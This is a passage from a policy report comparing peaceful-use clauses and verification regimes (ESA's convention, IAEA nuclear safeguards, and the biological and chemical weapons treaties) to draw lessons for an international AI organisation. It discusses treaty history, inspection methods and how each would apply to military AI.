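CERN is also a poor model for an AI body. Results in particle physics usually need years of engineering before an army can use them, if it ever can, while a published AI model can be in military use the same day. The publication rule that protects CERN from military work could therefore give every armed force in the world access to an AI laboratory's models.

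### The European Space Agency's move into defence

The European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation with 23 member states, separate from the European Union. Under Article II of its 1975 convention, ESA promotes cooperation in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes". This is a scope limit, like CERN's. The article does not list prohibited activities or use the word "military".

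For decades ESA presented itself as a civilian agency. Breaking Defense's *In historic shift, ESA poised to take on defense role* (2025) says it "assiduously disavowed" any connection to military space work from its founding. But in January 1998, Physics World's *ESA plans worry staff* relayed a report that ESA was considering joint programmes with the military and that its staff were divided over the idea. A few years later ESA began working with the EU on Galileo, a satellite navigation system with both civilian and military uses. Klimburg-Witjes, in *The ESA Agenda 2025*, writes that ESA played down Galileo's military side in public and talked about its benefits for science and the environment.

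Klimburg-Witjes quotes ESA's director general, Jean-Jacques Dordain, as saying more directly in 2014 that ESA was "not a civilian agency" but "an agency for peaceful purposes", and that it would develop programmes for European defence policy if Europe needed them. His distinction depends on reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive".

ESA's lawyers gave the reading a legal basis. Ferrazzani (2016), in *The European Space Agency as a European Institution*, wrote that lawyers should interpret the phrase with due regard to the UN Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and customary law. A paper from UNOOSA (2018), the UN's office for outer space affairs, uses almost the same words. Because the Charter includes the right of self-defence, this interpretation allows a good deal of military activity.

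The war in Ukraine and doubts about American support then gave members a strong reason to use that room. The current director general, Josef Aschbacher, announced a programme called European Resilience from Space in May 2025, and the ESA (2025) Council passed a resolution in June that allowed work on it to proceed. In October he told Posaner (2025), in *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, that defence had once been a "forbidden" topic at the agency. He said the convention did not need changing because members had discussed the matter at length in 2024 and "peaceful purposes" now covered defence. The best proof that they agreed, he said, was their request for a programme.

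Ministers approved the programme in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025. In a statement afterwards, ESA (2025) described a "clear mandate" to use space for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called this a historic change. The programme has a budget of €1.35 billion over three years, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025). That is about 6 per cent of the €22.3 billion members committed in total. The money goes first to technology for a network of observation satellites that would send governments and armed forces very detailed images less than 30 minutes apart. The plan also includes navigation and secure communications.

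ESA, which has a peaceful-purposes clause, was now asking for defence money. It left the programme open for further contributions for a year. According to Payload, Aschbacher told reporters that it was probably too late in 2025 to move money from ordinary defence budgets into ESA, and that he hoped to collect more.

In January 2026 ESA appointed the head of a new directorate whose tasks include supporting member states' security and defence priorities. By June, European officials had agreed the main performance requirements for the observation system, according to Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash* (2026). On 17 September ESA signed contracts with the companies ICEYE and Leonardo to lead competing studies of how to build it (ESA, 2026). The EU expects its full programme to begin in 2028.

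ESA has kept some distance from armed forces. Member states can choose whether to take part, and Aschbacher has said that ESA does not intend to operate military satellites. The observation system will belong to the EU. But these are policy limits, and the members could relax them as they relaxed the meaning of "peaceful".

### Is ESA's reading lawful?

ESA told Parsonson that Article II prohibits only "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace", and that international law does not ban dual-use work as such. It added that the agency and its members had "consistently" interpreted the clause this way.

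If "peaceful" means only "non-aggressive", it is hard to see what "exclusively" adds, since nobody would have expected the ten European governments that founded ESA to give it even partly aggressive purposes. The Outer Space Treaty also fits poorly with ESA's reading. Its one binding use of "exclusively for peaceful purposes" appears beside a ban on military bases on the Moon, which suggests that the phrase means "non-military". ESA could reply that the drafters would not have needed to list such bans if the phrase already excluded everything military. Both arguments are reasonable, so the context does not settle the meaning.

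Recent practice, at least, favours ESA. Its members' ministers have approved the programme, many members have funded it, and none appears to have brought a legal challenge. Because participation is optional, a government with doubts can decline to contribute without objecting. Its silence would probably still count as acceptance under the Vienna rules, since a vote on a defence programme is an obvious time to object.

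The claim of consistency is weaker. Madden, who supports ESA's reading, says that the agency stayed out of security and defence in its early years and has read the clause broadly for at least the last 20 years. Defence24's *ESA launches into European defence* goes further and says that ESA "was never meant to contribute to European defence". ESA may have simply declined to do something the convention allowed, but a government official reading the convention in 1985 would have had little reason to expect a reconnaissance programme.

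In 2021, Klimburg-Witjes argued that the vague wording gave ESA leeway to support military activities and asked whether openly military programmes would conflict with the convention. She also feared that closer ties to armed forces would make ESA less useful for cooperation with partners outside Europe, such as Canada.

Parsonson accepts that ESA is on firm legal ground but worries about the practical consequences. An enemy may treat space infrastructure as a military target once it serves armed forces. He cites a commercial ground station in Israel that Hezbollah hit with a missile in 2026 after identifying it as a military communications site. Defence may also draw money away from exploration. In Bremen, members pledged €166.63 million for the new programme's Earth observation part, against a target of €100 million, but only about €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion that ESA wanted for human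 and robotic exploration. These figures do not prove that defence took money from exploration, which still received €200 million more than in the previous period.

ESA's clause probably delayed open defence work at the agency, but it did not stop the agency's members from building military satellites at home. By 2025, several had roughly ten each. The IISL notes that ESA's convention gives it no direct regulatory power over its members, so ESA could not have objected.

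### What made the wording hold

| Place or body | Specific limits | Outside checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | No bases, fortifications, manoeuvres or weapons tests | Inspection at any time | No open militarisation |
| The Moon | Similar list, plus no weapons of mass destruction | Visits with notice, never used | No bases of any kind yet |
| Earth orbit | No weapons of mass destruction | None | Many military satellites |
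| CERN | List of permitted research; no military work | Published results | Remains a civilian laboratory |
| ESA | None beyond "exclusively peaceful" | None in the peaceful-purposes clause | Defence programme since 2025 |

The phrase "exclusively peaceful" cannot explain these results, because nearly the same words apply to the Moon and to ESA. ESA's case is the most useful for finding a cause, because its text stayed the same for 50 years while the amount of military help its members wanted from it changed. When they wanted little, the clause seemed firm. Antarctica and CERN have the same advantage, since most armies would gain very little from fortifying an ice sheet or misusing a particle accelerator.

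Specific prohibitions help because they make it easier to see when states change their position. ESA's members could go from reading "peaceful" as non-military to reading it as non-aggressive without amending the convention. A state that wanted to build a fort in Antarctica would have to break an express ban or persuade the other parties to change the treaty. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also suggests that a precise prohibition can last where the military stakes are high, although most states had other ways to deliver those weapons.

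These cases are least informative about inspection. Observers can go anywhere in Antarctica, but they have not had to catch a state with a strong reason to cheat. Inspectors of nuclear plants have faced much harder opponents.

Military AI seems closer to the case of Earth orbit than to that of Antarctica, because armed forces already depend on AI and expect a great deal from it. A general promise of peaceful use would therefore come under the same pressure as ESA's clause, probably from the start.

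### Three AI systems under both readings

Suppose the members of an AI body promised to use AI "exclusively for peaceful purposes" without defining "peaceful". The table applies the two readings to a model that schedules an army's deliveries of fuel and spare parts, a system that detects missile launches in satellite data, and a tool that recommends targets for air strikes.

| System | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading |
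|---|---|---|
| Logistics model | Breach | No breach, unless it supplies an aggressive war |
| Missile-warning system | Breach | No breach in ordinary defensive use |
| Target-selection tool | Breach | Depends on the war |

The non-military reading forbids every military use, so it is easy to apply once an official knows who uses the system. But it forbids an army from scheduling lorries with AI just as it forbids selecting targets with it, even though a supermarket chain may use almost the same logistics software. With an exception like the one in the Antarctic Treaty, the army could use that software to deliver tents after an earthquake, but not to supply tank exercises.

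A strict clause would forbid missile warning along with every other military use, and the loss here would be greater. A reliable warning system can tell a launch from a forest fire or sunlight on clouds, which makes an accidental nuclear war less likely. On the non-aggressive reading, missile warning is the easiest of the three examples to defend, although a rival might still worry that a government with excellent warning and good missile defences would be more willing to start a conflict.

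The target-selection tool shows why the non-aggressive reading is weak. If one country invades another and both use the tool, only the invader breaches the clause, but both governments will probably say they are acting in self-defence. An inspector cannot tell from the software which government is right, because that depends on who started the war. Before a war there is usually no aggression to find, so the clause would do almost nothing to stop a state from developing the tool.

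To prevent that, drafters would have to name the system or function they want to prohibit, as the Antarctic Treaty does with fortifications, or define the permitted purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. For example, a rule requiring human approval for every target would bind both armies before and during a war.

WAICO's term "civilian" is better than "peaceful" at keeping military work out of an organisation, as Dordain's remark about ESA shows. WAICO's Council could not easily classify an air force as civilian on the grounds that it was defensive. If an air force asked for help with its missile-warning system, WAICO should refuse, whereas ESA could agree under its reading of its own convention.

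## How did the promise of peaceful nuclear use become something inspectors could check?

States have let outsiders check promises of peaceful use more extensively in nuclear energy than in space or basic research. They built the present system over about four decades, beginning with the IAEA's Statute in 1956, and made two of the largest changes each after a state had exploited a gap in the rules.

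Promises of peaceful nuclear use need checking because civilian and military programmes share materials. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium in its fuel. A reprocessing plant can chemically separate the plutonium, which the owner can then use in new fuel or a bomb. Enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium, can also make reactor fuel or weapons material.

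### 1956: conditions on assistance

The Statute charged the IAEA with spreading civilian nuclear technology and preventing military use of its help. Article II requires the Agency to prevent such use only "so far as it is able", so it owes its best effort rather than a guarantee.

The IAEA received strong powers over the projects it helped. It could examine a reactor's design before approving it, demand operating records, and require a state to hand over surplus plutonium for storage to prevent stockpiling. Its inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data" that they needed to account for the material.

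At first these powers covered very little. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the first rules, from 1961, applied only to small research facilities and reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962. The Agency extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964, to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

Many countries bought reactors from other governments rather than through the IAEA. Some suppliers sent their own inspectors and later asked the IAEA to take over. The result was an *item-specific* agreement, which lists particular reactors, fuel or equipment and bans their use for any military purpose. It does not cover the buyer's other plants. India, Israel and Pakistan still have such agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

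Safeguards have mostly not covered training. Under rules the IAEA's board adopted in 1977, fellowships and scientific visits normally require no safeguards. If the staff think such visits add up to a "substantial contribution" to a project in a sensitive field, they refer the matter to the board. The rule is practical, since inspectors have no way to measure what a visiting engineer has learned as they can weigh plutonium.

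### 1974: India's "peaceful" explosion

India's case showed how little a promise of peaceful use could achieve without a clear definition or inspections. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS under a 1956 agreement in which India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. The agreement predated the IAEA's safeguards, and no international inspectors tracked the plutonium the reactor produced. India separated some of that plutonium in its own plant and used it to set off an underground nuclear explosion in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

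The Indian government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The idea was respectable at the time, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and for extracting gas. But the same device can be used to dig a harbour or destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the Indian project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

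Canada had told India in 1971 that it would reconsider their cooperation if India used Canadian supplies for an explosive device. India did not accept that reading of the agreement. Canada suspended cooperation after India's test and ended it in 1976, but by then India had the plutonium and the knowledge. The Indian government could decide for itself what "peaceful" meant, as the members of the European Space Agency could decades later.

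The IAEA responded by tightening the wording of its item-specific agreements, which since 1975 have expressly banned using listed items in any nuclear explosive device, whatever the owner calls the device.

Exporting countries also tightened their rules. Since 1971, some of them had been meeting as the Zangger Committee to agree on which exports should require safeguards. A United Nations paper (2000) sets out the committee's conditions for sales to states that are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and not recognised as nuclear-weapon states. The buyer must not use the material in nuclear explosives and must accept IAEA safeguards on it. It may resell the material to another such state only if that state accepts safeguards too.

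India's test led seven exporters to form a second group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. The group could include France, then a major exporter outside the NPT. Under the guidelines, members should show special restraint when selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, because an enrichment or reprocessing plant brings a country close to a bomb even if it has broken no promise.

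Supplier controls affect only what a state needs to buy, and they depend on the exporters' politics. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, India agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under inspection, and it kept its weapons programme.

### From listed items to a whole country

India had never joined the NPT, so its 1974 nuclear test did not break the treaty. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", which rules out even explosions that a government considers peaceful.

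These states also accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, including uranium they mined and enriched themselves. Each concludes a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA, based on a 1971 model. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The NPT covers far more material than the older item-specific agreements, but it forbids fewer uses of that material. An item-specific agreement bars a state from using a listed reactor for any military purpose, while inspectors under the NPT's comprehensive agreements look only for diversion to nuclear explosives.

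| Type of agreement | Who has one | What inspectors cover | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | India, Israel, Pakistan | Listed reactors, fuel and equipment | Any military use |
| Comprehensive | NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Use in nuclear explosives |
| Voluntary offer | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | Civilian sites that the IAEA picks from the state's list | Removal of material, unless the agreement allows it |

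### How safeguards work, step by step

Under a comprehensive agreement, checking a country involves five steps.

1. Declaration. The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the layout of each plant. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the design of a new plant as soon as a government decides to build it. Before that, a government could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

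2. Material accounting. The operator keeps accounts for each area of a plant, recording everything that enters and leaves. At intervals the operator measures what is there and compares the result with the books.

3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors seal containers and reactor cores, so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened them. Cameras record what happens between visits.

4. Inspection. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for a laboratory. They can also identify material in a closed container from the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off. A cheating state might install dummy fuel assemblies, falsify records or borrow material from another plant for the day of the visit.

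5. Conclusion. The IAEA judges whether the declaration is *correct*, meaning that the declared material is still where it should be. It also tries to judge whether the declaration is *complete*, meaning that the state has no nuclear material it failed to declare.

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA plans its work around a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material with which it "cannot exclude" someone making a nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched below that level.

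These figures allow for losses in manufacturing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says it is incorrect to describe them as the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often do. A state with skilled weapon designers could build one with less, so 7 kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough.

The IAEA also bases its detection goals on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into bomb components. It estimates that a well-prepared state would need seven to ten days starting from plutonium metal, one to three months from plutonium still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. The IAEA (2026) therefore aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

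### A material balance with measurement error

The central calculation in material accounting is simple:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives another 800 kilograms in spent fuel, and ships out 790. If the operator measures 54 kilograms in the plant at the end of the year, 6 kilograms are unaccounted for (50 + 800 − 790 − 54).

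Those 6 kilograms may be a measurement error, or plutonium stuck to pipes and tanks. The IAEA expects an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 1 per cent at a plant that reprocesses plutonium. For 800 kilograms, that is about 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity, so a gap of 6 kilograms is unremarkable.

The error also limits inspectors' ability to detect a theft of plutonium. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases, they can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645 × 8, or about 13.2 kilograms. If a thief took 8 kilograms, the measured gap would exceed that threshold only about 26 per cent of the time. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 26 kilograms, or more than three significant quantities.

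At a plant a tenth of the size, the same percentage error would be 0.8 kilograms, and a loss of 8 kilograms would stand out. So material accounting becomes less decisive as an industry grows, even if its instruments remain equally accurate. Operators can balance their accounts more often, which helps detect a sudden theft. It helps less when someone removes a few hundred grams a month, because each loss is hidden by that month's measurement error. Seals and cameras help in such cases because they can reveal the removal itself.

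Most nuclear sites are easier to check than this one. An ordinary power reactor uses fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero.

### 1991: Iraq and the sites nobody had declared

Material accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that they did not visit. Its main method used large electromagnets, a technique from the American bomb project of the 1940s that most experts considered obsolete.

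After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in April 1991. With help from foreign intelligence, the inspectors uncovered the enrichment programme within months. They later learned that Iraq had also started a crash programme to build one bomb after invading Kuwait in August 1990. It planned to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel that was under safeguards, but the war interrupted the work.

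Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen them, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The IAEA already had the right and duty to apply safeguards to all of Iraq's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but its routine inspections concentrated on agreed points in declared plants. The 1971 model agreement required it to avoid hampering nuclear industries and to ask for no more information than it needed. Governments had wanted inspections that their companies could tolerate, and Iraq exploited the resulting limits.

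In 1993 the IAEA began a reform known as Programme 93+2. The agency could introduce some measures under its existing agreements, but others needed new consent from each state, so in May 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement.

A state with an Additional Protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. It must also let inspectors into more places, often with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory examine the dust, because a few particles can reveal unreported uranium enrichment in the building.

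With this wider access, the IAEA can reach what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. For 2025 it reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The evaluation can take years, so a state without the broader conclusion is not necessarily under suspicion.

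The protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force had no protocol, according to IAEA figures. The European Union calls the two agreements together the "current verification standard", but not every NPT member accepts that description. The treaty's May 2026 review conference discussed the protocol and was the third in a row to close without an agreed final document, according to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

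Baker finds no known major failure of the combined system, whereas inspections under the older agreements missed undeclared sites more than once. This is encouraging, but few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under the stronger rules, and an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record. Inspectors also rely on national intelligence agencies for tips about secret sites and on governments for access, which Iran has restricted and North Korea has ended.

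Safeguards appear to have constrained Iraq. It kept most of its weapons work out of its declared plants and spent heavily on a slow method that it could develop in secret. An open programme with imported equipment would probably have been faster.

### Five weapons programmes outside the system

The NPT leaves the weapons programmes of five states alone. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. But they do not have to accept safeguards, even on their power stations.

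In 1967, while the treaty was still under negotiation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed a text that required only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. They feared that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a commercial disadvantage. In response, the United States offered to open civilian plants of its own to inspection, and this offer became a binding agreement in 1980. The other four recognised nuclear powers later made similar offers.

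Under these *voluntary offer* agreements, the state lists civilian sites and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. Inspectors check whether material has left the chosen sites in a way the agreement does not allow. At a Chinese power reactor, they can therefore confirm that the fuel is still there, but they cannot tell how many warheads China is building elsewhere. Voluntary offers reduce the commercial unfairness but do not limit the arsenals. American and Soviet or Russian arsenals were limited by separate treaties between the two countries, some of which had their own inspections.

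Another gap, open to every NPT member, is military use other than explosives. A nuclear reactor can power a submarine, which is plainly military but is not a nuclear explosive. The 1971 model agreement therefore allows a state to take nuclear material out of safeguards for such a purpose.

The state must tell the IAEA what it is doing and confirm that it will not use the material in weapons. It must also make sure that the plan breaks no other promise. For example, it could not use uranium received through an IAEA project, because project agreements ban all military uses. The state and the Agency then agree on when safeguards stop and resume, and the Agency must know the total quantity of material involved. It does not approve the military activity or receive secret information about it.

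Inspectors cannot measure the fuel in a military submarine while it is at sea. Some submarine reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and one core can contain many times the 25 kilograms that count as a significant quantity. No state appears to have used the exemption yet, but Australia and Brazil are both planning nuclear-powered submarines. The European Union noted, without naming the states, that consultations on the arrangements were continuing in June 2026.

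### Lessons for an organisation led by a military power

Like the early IAEA, WAICO has a sponsor with a large military programme in the technology it covers. The United States led the creation of the IAEA while building thousands of nuclear weapons. The Agency never gained any control over those weapons, but it did come to constrain many other states. An organisation can therefore be useful even if its founder stays outside the rules, although it will not constrain the programme that the founder's rivals fear most.

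The nuclear powers had particular advantages in persuading others to accept this arrangement. They and a few allies controlled reactors and fuel that other countries wanted, and many governments feared a nuclear-armed neighbour more than they resented the five existing powers. The treaty could also divide states by a simple fact, since only five had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Military AI has no equivalent date, because many armed forces already use AI for intelligence and planning. An exemption for existing users would therefore cover most of the states that matter.

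The IAEA Statute has always let the Agency apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks. The drafters of the NPT could therefore give the Agency the inspection work in 1968 without rewriting its founding treaty. WAICO would also need such a provision to follow this path, but Magliveras describes none in its agreement, which is limited to civilian AI in any case.

Checks on civilian AI would be easier to add. Baker observes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, and that IAEA inspections began with research reactors. WAICO could likewise start by lending models or computing power for non-military use only and asking borrowers to report how they use them. It is less clear whether anyone could check those reports, because a borrower can copy a model without anything going missing.

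China could also make a voluntary offer to open some of its civilian AI laboratories to visits by other members, which would make it easier to ask smaller states to do the same. But under a nuclear voluntary offer, the state decides which sites are eligible for inspection, and China would have no reason to include a laboratory that works for its armed forces.

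## What do the biological and chemical weapons treaties show about bans defined by purpose?

Nuclear inspectors start with a scarce substance they can weigh, but microbes and toxic chemicals are far more common because hospitals, laboratories and factories use them every day. The drafters of the biological and chemical weapons treaties therefore used a *general-purpose criterion*, a rule that bans or allows any item according to why someone holds it.

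### The purpose test in the two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria, but a tonne would be hard to justify.

The convention also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Switzerland pointed out that hardly any equipment is used only for biological weapons, and reserved the right to decide for itself what the ban covered. The United States objected, arguing that the ban covered items whose design showed that they could have no other use, or whose makers intended them for hostile use. Few items would meet those criteria, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview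 by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar test. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, lists the permitted purposes on its website: peaceful uses (such as industry and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity.

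The Chemical Weapons Convention's military exception allows an air force to store tonnes of poisonous rocket fuel as long as it uses the fuel in rockets. The convention bans only one military purpose, using poison as a weapon, and the ban applies to attackers and defenders alike. It therefore avoids the argument over whether "peaceful" means non-military or non-aggressive.

The test also covers chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent. Trapp and Tang (2021) explain in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* that Novichoks were not yet listed but were still chemical weapons because of how the attackers used them.

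### Why AI is closer to microbes than to plutonium

A nuclear inspector would report 8 kilograms of missing plutonium whatever the owner intended. But an inspector who finds anthrax bacteria in a freezer learns very little until somebody explains why they are there. AI resembles the anthrax case, as the example of the hospital's translation model showed.

AI models also resemble biological weapons in how easily they can be copied. A few bacteria can grow into a vat of them within days, so inspectors who weigh a laboratory's stock learn little about how much it could have next week. AI models are even easier to copy. Chemical weapons are harder to multiply, because a factory has to buy ingredients for every tonne it makes.

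But the comparison with AI is limited. Both treaties could ban a whole category of weapon because most armies can do without germs and poison gas, whereas few would agree to do without AI.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, but no inspectorate. Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final wording. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

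The United States and the Soviet Union, which settled the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, treated their own programmes very differently. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature.

That programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Federation of American Scientists puts its peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000, and some other estimates are higher. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. At least seven or eight plants were ready for a major war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

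Much of this work went on behind a civilian front, Biopreparat, which made medicines and vaccines. About half its staff worked on cures and antidotes, while the other half developed weapons. An outsider would have found it hard to tell which kind of work a particular laboratory did.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no other member of the treaty had the right to send inspectors. Western governments got firm evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed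 and agreed to open the sites, but talks on access collapsed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

Without inspections, the Soviet government could not confirm that the Americans were complying either. After the 1969 renunciation, US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. It was still foolish, because the two countries were negotiating a ban at the time.

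### Half a century without verification

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped. Wasil and colleagues cite American concern about proprietary information, since visitors to a drug company might learn its trade secrets. American officials also argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat. This objection is harder to answer, because a cheat could clean a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, before the visitors arrived.

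Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December, before a review conference in 2027.

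The figure overstates how close the group is to agreement. The group works by consensus, and even the formally agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless members accept the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned whether any verification arrangements should be legally binding. If adopted, the report would only create another group to discuss verification.

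### How chemical inspectors check a purpose

Inspectors cannot check what a state intends to do with a chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three *schedules* and sets stricter requirements for those with fewer civilian uses. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit, but what is illegal still depends on purpose.

| Group | Example | A plant declares it above | Routine inspections |
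|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, with almost no civilian use | Almost any production; a state may hold 1 tonne in total | Of every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times that amount |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some types | Above 200 tonnes |

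A state may have one small facility to make Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks, and inspectors visit it twice a year on average, according to the American Chemical Society.

Suppose a dye factory declares that last year it used 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Inspectors compare the purchase records, the remaining stock and the sales of dye. If the dye accounts for only 30 tonnes, the manager has to explain the other 20. The inspectors can also take samples to check for Schedule 1 chemicals, which a dye factory has no reason to make. They can establish that the stated purpose does not fit the quantity without knowing what the manager intended.

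The treaty applies the same reasoning to buildings. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes a plant for any chemical that could serve as a weapon and that nobody needs in amounts above 1 tonne a year for permitted purposes, unless the plant's capacity is below 1 tonne. A state that builds a larger plant therefore can't justify it by citing a small civilian use.

### What inspectors destroyed, and what they missed

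By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles its members had declared, 72,304 tonnes in total (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Both missed the final deadline of 2012. The other members asked for progress reports and avoided calling any country "non-compliant".

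"Declared" is an important qualification. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of everything it declared, but the OPCW's director-general could never certify that the declaration was complete. Investigators later attributed several chemical attacks to the Syrian armed forces, and members suspended Syria's voting rights. They restored those rights in July 2026, after a change of government (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In September 2026 the OPCW confirmed that the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The old government had probably left these bombs out of its declaration.

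Inspections also need money. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full share. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW might have to pause its work in Syria.

### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

Routine inspectors go to declared plants, so they could miss a secret one, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members (31 states) vote against it within 12 hours.

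No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection when Trapp and Tang wrote in 2021, and none appears to have done so since. They suggest several reasons. A request is an open accusation that could lead to sanctions, and some governments call it a "measure of last resort". It also pushes the Executive Council towards a vote, although members had long preferred to decide by consensus.

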